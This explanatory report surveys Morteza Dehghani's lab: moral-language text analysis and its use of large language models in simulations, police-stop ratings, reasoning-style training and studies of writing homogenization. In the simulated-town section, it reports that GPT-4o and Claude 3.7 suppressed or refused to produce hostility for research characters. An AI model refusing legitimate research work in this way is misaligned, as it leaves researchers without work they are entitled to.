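According to USC Dornsife, the laboratory uses psychological theory to guide its text analysis and combines that analysis with behavioral experiments and brain scans. It aims to study people's values without giving them a preset questionnaire. The group often finds a pattern in a large body of text and then tests it on people. These steps work well together because text shows what people write when no researcher is asking, and an experiment can show whether one thing causes another.

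### Purity and distance on Twitter

The clearest example is *Purity Homophily in Social Networks* (2016), in which Dehghani, Johnson and colleagues asked which moral similarities matter most for homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself. They collected over 730,000 tweets about the 2013 shutdown, removed retweets, scored the rest with the vector method, and mapped who followed whom among 188,467 users. They measured the distance between two users as the number of links on the shortest path between them.

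In a random sample of ten million pairs of users, those further apart in the network differed more in how much purity language they used. The average difference rose from 0.028 for directly connected users to 0.047 for users five links apart. No other moral foundation showed the same steady rise. The pattern also held within the liberal and conservative clusters, so party alone did not explain it.

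The effect is small. The correlation was 0.137, so purity differences account for less than 2% of the variation in distance. When the team used each foundation to predict distance, the typical error was 0.665 links for purity and 0.668 for each of the others. With millions of pairs, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The paper's claim that purity differences "strongly predict social distance" is too strong.

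Purity may also have stood out because it is the easiest moral concern for programs to detect. In 2021 Kennedy, Atari and colleagues compared the Facebook posts of 2,691 people with their answers to a questionnaire on moral concerns, and found that purity was the easiest to trace in language and fairness the hardest. The topic could have mattered too, since the shutdown was a fight over a health care law and purity lists tend to include words about disease. But purity predicted distance better than a general category of biological words did, so talk about health can't be the whole explanation.

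The correlation also cannot show whether people follow those who share their values or pick up the language of those they already follow. The team therefore ran two experiments in which online participants judged a set of acts and then learned how their answers compared with a stranger's. In the first, with 235 people in the analysis, the stranger agreed with them on four foundations and disagreed on one. Those who disagreed about purity wanted to sit further away and keep the stranger out of their social circles. In the second, with 557 people, learning that the stranger shared their views on purity drew people closer than learning of any other similarity. Participants did not infer that the stranger shared their politics or religion, so such an inference cannot explain the result.

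These experiments show a causal effect, but only on the feelings people reported about an imaginary person. Someone who would rather not share a bench with a stranger may still follow that stranger on Twitter, perhaps to argue with them.

### Protests and hate groups

In *Moralization in Social Networks and the Emergence of Violent Protests*, Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018) studied the 2015 Baltimore protests, which followed the death of Freddie Gray, a young Black man, from injuries he suffered in police custody. They trained a neural network on hand-labeled tweets, then used it to find moral language in about 18 million others. Moral tweets were more common on days when protests turned violent, and the number of them per hour helped predict how many arrests would follow.

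A forecast like this could be useful even if the tweets cause nothing, but it isn't evidence that moral talk produces violence. A funeral or a new video can prompt both angry tweets and angry crowds, and many of the people tweeting were far from Baltimore. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of violence because they depend on what the police decide to do.

The group's experiments fill part of this gap. People were more willing to accept violence at a protest when they saw the issue as a moral one, especially when they believed that others shared their view. The second condition is the most interesting, because social media easily leads people to think that everyone agrees with them. Still, participants only said what they would find acceptable, and far more people approve of violence than commit it.

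In *Investigating the Role of Group-Based Morality in Extreme Behavioral Expressions of Prejudice*, Hoover, Atari and colleagues (2021) proposed that many people who commit hateful acts believe they are right to do so because they are defending their group against wrongdoers. In the first of five studies, they used survey answers to estimate the moral values of people in US counties and compared these with the number of hate groups in each county. Counties where people cared more about loyalty, authority and purity tended to have more hate groups.

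Dehghani and Hoover had already worked on the main technical problem, that people who volunteer for online surveys are not a representative sample of their county. But even with better estimates of a county's average values, we can infer little about the members of a hate group, who may number only a dozen in a county of 100,000. Perhaps such groups settle where they expect to be tolerated, or perhaps a county's history shapes both its values and the groups there.

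The other four studies therefore looked at individuals. People who put more weight on group-based values were more likely to think extreme acts against marginalized groups were justified, partly because they believed those groups had done something morally wrong. This evidence bears more directly on the theory, but values and beliefs about wrongdoing may well influence each other. Someone who already dislikes a group has a motive to believe it has done wrong. The research also concerns Americans, and most people who value loyalty, authority and purity never join a hate group.

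### Moral foundations in Iran

All of this work relies on a theory that psychologists tested mostly on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. Atari, Graham and Dehghani examined it elsewhere in *Foundations of Morality in Iran* (2020). They started with the theory's standard questionnaire, then built a second account of Iranian values from the bottom up. An important value in this account was *qeirat*, a duty to guard and protect one's female relatives, partner, family and country.

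Rezvani Nejad and colleagues published a comment on the data in the journal *Evolution and Human Behavior*, and Atari, Graham and Dehghani replied there in 2021 with *Toward a Cumulative Science of Non-WEIRD Morality*.

Such data are hard to interpret. If Iranians' answers to a translated questionnaire do not fall into the expected five groups, the theory may be wrong about Iran, or the translation may have changed what the questions mean. *Qeirat* is also hard to interpret, because it could be a separate moral concern or a local combination of loyalty, purity and authority. To decide between these, researchers would need to test whether it predicts judgments that the five foundations together do not.

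Text analysis has the same problem. A researcher who uses a word list or a set of labels based on the five foundations has already decided what to look for and could miss *qeirat*.

### Students and collaborators

Six former members appear repeatedly on these papers. Each is first author on at least one paper in Dehghani's USC Dornsife publication list with Dehghani as last author, a position that usually goes to the supervisor in these fields.

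| Member | Doctoral field | Dehghani supervised? | Next posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Hoover | Psychology | Yes | Postdoctoral researcher, Northwestern |
| Mohammad Atari | Psychology | Yes | Postdoctoral researcher, Harvard; then faculty, University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| Aida Mostafazadeh Davani | Computer science | Yes | Google Research |
| Brendan Kennedy | Computer science | Yes | Not confirmed |
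| Reihane Boghrati | Computer science | Yes | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Pennsylvania; then faculty, Arizona State University |
| Justin Garten | Computer science | Probably | Not confirmed |

Among his senior collaborators, Jesse Graham contributed the moral theory and kept publishing with Dehghani after leaving USC for the University of Utah. Heng Ji, a specialist in extracting information from text, worked on the protest study. Xiang Ren, a computer scientist at USC, joined the group's work on detecting hate speech. In 2017 Dehghani, Kaplan and their colleagues reported that they could use brain scans to identify which story a person was reading. They matched brain activity to a vector for the story's meaning, and the method worked even when they had computed the vector from a translation into another language.

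Ashish Vaswani co-authored that brain study, and Niki Parmar co-authored both the purity study and the paper on TACIT. Both names also appear on *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They are almost certainly the same people, since both transformer authors had studied computer science at USC. They worked with Dehghani before that paper or at about the same time, but they did not build the transformer in his laboratory.

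## What has he found and said about large language models?

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Dehghani's group uses them as research tools, trains them on ideas from psychology, and studies how chatbot editing affects people's writing. Junior researchers lead most of this work. Suhaib Abdurahman, who moved from process engineering to social psychology, led the papers on research methods, and Zhivar Sourati, a doctoral student in computer science, led those on writing.

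### Chatbots as research participants

A chatbot can fill in a questionnaire in seconds for almost nothing, so some psychologists have asked whether it could replace human participants. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (2024), Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues named the careless use of these models "GPTology". They compared it to the early days of brain scanning, when one team found "activity" in the brain of a dead salmon. The paper came out during a boom in which social science articles using generative AI grew by about 500% from 2023 to 2024, according to *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (2025).

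Dehghani and his colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on six moral concerns 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 3,902 people from 19 populations. Depending on the concern, the model's answers varied 43 to 121 times less than people's, even at the settings that produce the most variety.

The reason lies in how a model chooses its words. The probability that it picks option *i* is

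P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T)

where zᵢ is the model's score for that option and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose "agree" scores 2 and "disagree" scores 1. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "agree" 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. The spread shows only how strongly the model favors one answer. This is like asking one person the same question 1,000 times, when psychologists want to know how 1,000 people differ.

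Repeating one prompt is likely to produce little variety. Researchers who favor simulated participants often give each participant a different background, which is a fairer test. However, Abdurahman and colleagues cite studies in which this also failed to reproduce human variety.

The team then had several programs label the moral language in 2,983 social media posts. They graded each program by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a program finds more of the right labels and assigns fewer wrong ones. Without examples, ChatGPT scored 0.22, below a word-counting program at 0.27. BERT, a much smaller language model that the team had trained on labeled posts, scored 0.48. After the same training, ChatGPT had the best score, 0.53. Training on examples therefore mattered more than size.

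GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The team's advice to check a model against human labels for each new task remains more useful. Abdurahman, Dehghani and three others developed such advice into guidance for authors and journal reviewers in *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (2025). They ask authors to report their methods openly, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and companies keep changing their models. The field has also moved toward such guidance. In *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026), LMU Munich announced a reporting checklist by more than 80 experts.

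### A simulated town

In 2025 the group nevertheless ran an experiment on conflict with no human participants, working with Nour Kteily of Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) compares "realistic" threats, to a group's safety and resources, with "symbolic" threats, to its values and traditions. The two usually occur together in real conflicts, and researchers can't ethically impose either on people.

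The team used a virtual town with 25 characters, each with a job, a personality and a memory. A language model generated their actions and speech. The researchers split the characters at random into Group A and Group B and repeatedly gave them beliefs such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B". In other runs, the beliefs were about threatened traditions, both kinds of threat, or neither. The team ran each of the four conditions ten times for three simulated days, and the characters took 527,387 actions in all. The team used a second model to identify the hostile ones.

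The characters ran on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The team chose it because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility or refused to produce it.

Realistic threat had about twice the effect of symbolic threat on the hourly rate of hostile acts, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient for the combination was −0.15, so symbolic threat raised hostility on its own but added almost nothing (0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01) when characters already feared for their safety. Symbolic threat did more than realistic threat to make characters favor their own group, and it affected hostility almost entirely through that bias. Hateful talk in one hour did not predict hostile acts in the next.

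In 160 further runs, the team varied the size of the groups and where they lived. Segregation reduced hostility overall. The majority group produced most of the remaining hostility, but the difference between individual majority and minority characters was not statistically significant.

The researchers also studied the model's internal activity. They averaged this activity while the model wrote hostile replies and subtracted the average for peaceful ones to get a "hostility" pattern. Adding this pattern to the model's activity in new encounters raised the average hostility of its replies from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. But the internal patterns can't explain why realistic threat had the larger effect in the town. Statements about symbolic threat moved the model further toward the hostility pattern than statements about realistic threat did, and adding the symbolic-threat pattern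 increased hostility somewhat more than adding the realistic-threat pattern.

The simulation establishes cause and effect for these characters, because the researchers controlled their beliefs. The characters chose their own contacts, however, so the finding that peaceful contact came before calmer hours is only a correlation. The simulation may not show the same for people, because a language model is trained on many stories in which frightened people attack, and it may just be continuing the story. The result would then describe how people write about conflict, which is related to how they behave but isn't the same thing.

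The design may also favor realistic threat, because any character with a home has something to lose, while Group A had no traditions for Group B to attack. Abdurahman and colleagues respond that such minimal identities should weaken both kinds of threat. They add that the characters did report loyalty to their group and a sense of symbolic threat, but that doesn't show that both kinds weakened equally.

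The researchers call simulations a complement to human studies and propose modeling a real conflict, then comparing the simulation with what happened. For now, their simulation is most useful as a source of predictions. For instance, if symbolic threats matter mainly to people who feel physically safe, surveys in places with different levels of danger should show it. That kind of evidence is needed before acting on the paper's practical advice to reduce people's fear for their safety rather than just offer them more material benefits.

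### Respect in traffic stops

The case for using language models is stronger when they help researchers read real conversations. In the Everyday Respect project, Dehghani works with the political scientist Benjamin Graham, the engineer Shrikanth Narayanan and others on police body-camera footage from about 1,000 Los Angeles traffic stops in 2021 and 2022. For *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) had 27 people rate how respectful officers and drivers were on a scale from 1 to 5 and explain their ratings. Five of the raters had law enforcement experience, two had a history of arrest or incarceration, and 20 had neither.

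The team trained a language model to predict how a particular rater would judge a stop and what reasons that person would give, rather than averaging these opinions into one correct answer. The model first learned from the raters' own examples. Then the team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. To determine which explanations were better, the team used a second model to check them against a list of respectful and disrespectful behaviors, such as greeting the driver or using mocking language.

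The first step brought most of the improvement. The second raised the match with raters' explanations from 65.3% to 67.4% for officers and from 68.1% to 69.9% for drivers, and left the accuracy of the numerical ratings about the same.

A rater's history with the justice system was the only background factor that predicted the ratings, while age, gender and race did not. But 27 people are too few to rule out effects of race or age, and the two who had been arrested can't represent everyone in Los Angeles who has been. The model was most accurate for those two, with an average error of 0.35 points on officers, perhaps because the habits of two people are easier to learn than those of 20.

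The model also works only from transcripts, which don't capture the tone of voice that can make "Step out of the car, sir" courteous or menacing. The researchers plan to add sound and video, and want people to stay involved in the analysis rather than leave decisions to the software.

### Training models to answer fast or slow

In his thesis, Dehghani argued for machines that share people's moral judgments. More recently, his group has tried to shape how models reason. Psychologists often distinguish quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, analytical thinking (System 2). *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of AI models that reason step by step, presents the move toward System 2 as a major advance. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) objected that people need both, and that researchers had mostly neglected to ask when each works better.

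They built a set of 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and an analytical answer. An expert wrote ten examples, one for each of ten mental shortcuts, and GPT-4o produced the rest. The expert revised about a fifth of the answers. For a question about whether a fasting diet is effective, the intuitive answer cites the celebrities who swear by it, while the analytical answer focuses on scientific evidence and long-term health. They also made the intuitive and analytical answers almost equal in length, since longer answers tend to look better.

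The researchers then trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer one kind of answer. They used DPO and a simpler variant called SimPO, and tested the trained models on ten benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of them for Llama trained with DPO.

| Benchmark | Skill | Trained toward intuition | Original model | Trained toward analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
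| AddSub | Arithmetic | 80.8 | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq | Arithmetic | 77.2 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| Last letters | Symbols | 83.8 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| CSQA | Common sense | 72.8 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA | Common sense | 68.2 | 67.6 | 60.9 |

Analytical training clearly helped with arithmetic. Intuitive training helped much less, with a gain on CSQA of 17 correct answers out of 1,221 questions. Most of the gap on StrategyQA arose because the analytical model got worse, and that loss almost disappeared with SimPO. The results support the claim that an analytical style is not always better, but they give little reason to think an intuitive style makes a model more accurate.

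Intuitive training also had effects that may be useful, as the models gave shorter answers and, on commonsense questions, committed to them more readily. The analytical models used more words like "might" and "possibly". When the team mixed the two kinds of training answers in seven proportions, accuracy shifted gradually from one extreme to the other, so a developer could in principle choose a mix in between.

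Ziabari and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, not dedicated reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, the kind of system the survey praises. They trained the two models on a few thousand answers about everyday biases, which is very different from how o1 and R1 were trained. The findings may not carry over to today's much stronger models.

### Does AI make people write alike?

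The group's best-known work on language models is about how these models affect human writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing, then measured the variance of the scores. If three texts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their variance is 0.06. If they score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is the same but the variance is only about 0.007. A fall in variance means that the texts have become more alike in complexity, whether or not they have become simpler.

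The team first tracked this measure from 2018 onward in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, variance trended downward in all three. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before the release, and it fell faster afterward.

It is harder to show that AI caused this. The researchers used a program to detect AI-written text and found that the amount of such text helped predict later variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles. The Reddit model included terms for 20 months of past AI use, which makes it easy to fit noise when the data cover only 83 months and ChatGPT had been public for just two years of them.

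The team got better evidence from an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished 2,000 stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed much the same, but variance usually fell, with statistically significant drops of 21–50%. In at least one case it rose, by 23%, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The effect evidently depends on the model and the user's request.

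Sourati and colleagues next asked whether a rewritten text still reveals its author's traits. They trained classifiers to guess those traits from original texts, then applied the classifiers to the rewritten versions. The table gives the F1 scores, and its last column is calculated from them.

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
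|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The researchers describe an average drop of 6%. Because the classifiers were not very good to begin with, rewriting removed between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing for most traits, and nearly all of it for age. After rewriting, the classifiers also more often misclassified authors as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic.

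The rewritten texts may still contain some of the information that seemed lost. The classifiers had learned from unedited writing, so they may have been less accurate because the style was unfamiliar. The team could have measured how much information a chatbot removes by training new classifiers on rewritten texts.

The last part of the study is less convincing. The researchers checked whether known links between words and traits survived rewriting, and counted a link as lost when it was no longer statistically significant. By this standard the link between extraversion and pronouns was lost, even though the correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. Stronger links, such as the one between purity and religious words, survived.

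The findings matter for Dehghani's field, which treats what people write as evidence of what they value. If a chatbot has edited the text, researchers may measure the chatbot's style as well as the author's. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge a benefit, since a text that reveals less about its author is less useful for surveillance or discrimination.

### From writing to thought

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of other people's research, makes the bolder claim that language models may also narrow people's opinions and ways of reasoning. Models favor likely words, which tend to reflect dominant groups in Western societies. People then absorb this language, and it returns to the models as training data.

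Several experiments they cite support parts of this account. When Indians used an AI assistant to write about topics such as food, their essays were more like those of Americans. People who wrote with a model built to favor one side of an issue moved toward that side in a later survey. In another study, people came up with more ideas with ChatGPT's help, but the ideas were more alike.

These effects are mostly short-term, and an essay can change more easily than its writer's way of thinking. The review lists the long-term effects on thinking as an open question because nobody has followed users for long enough. The evidence that AI makes writing more uniform is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes thinking more uniform.

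The authors favor "pluralistic alignment", which means designing AI to serve people with different values and perspectives instead of a single norm. A later version of the paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. Grimmett reports in *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that the team wants developers to build more diversity into their models, based on real differences among people rather than random variation. USC Dornsife reported that Yalda Daryani, a doctoral student in social psychology, led a related review under Dehghani's guidance on how AI affects culture and how policy might respond.

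"People get used to this idealized, very predictable form of language," Dehghani said in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026). He added that even people who don't use chatbots start to write like them, because they want their writing to seem powerful and influential.

His group's data can't confirm that last point, since the study tracked texts and did not ask authors whether they had used AI. A study of speech by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also cited by Axios, provides stronger evidence. It drew on 740,249 hours of content and found that words ChatGPT favors, such as "delve" and "meticulous", have become more common in everyday conversation. People rarely have a chatbot at hand when they talk, so at least some of them have probably picked up its vocabulary.
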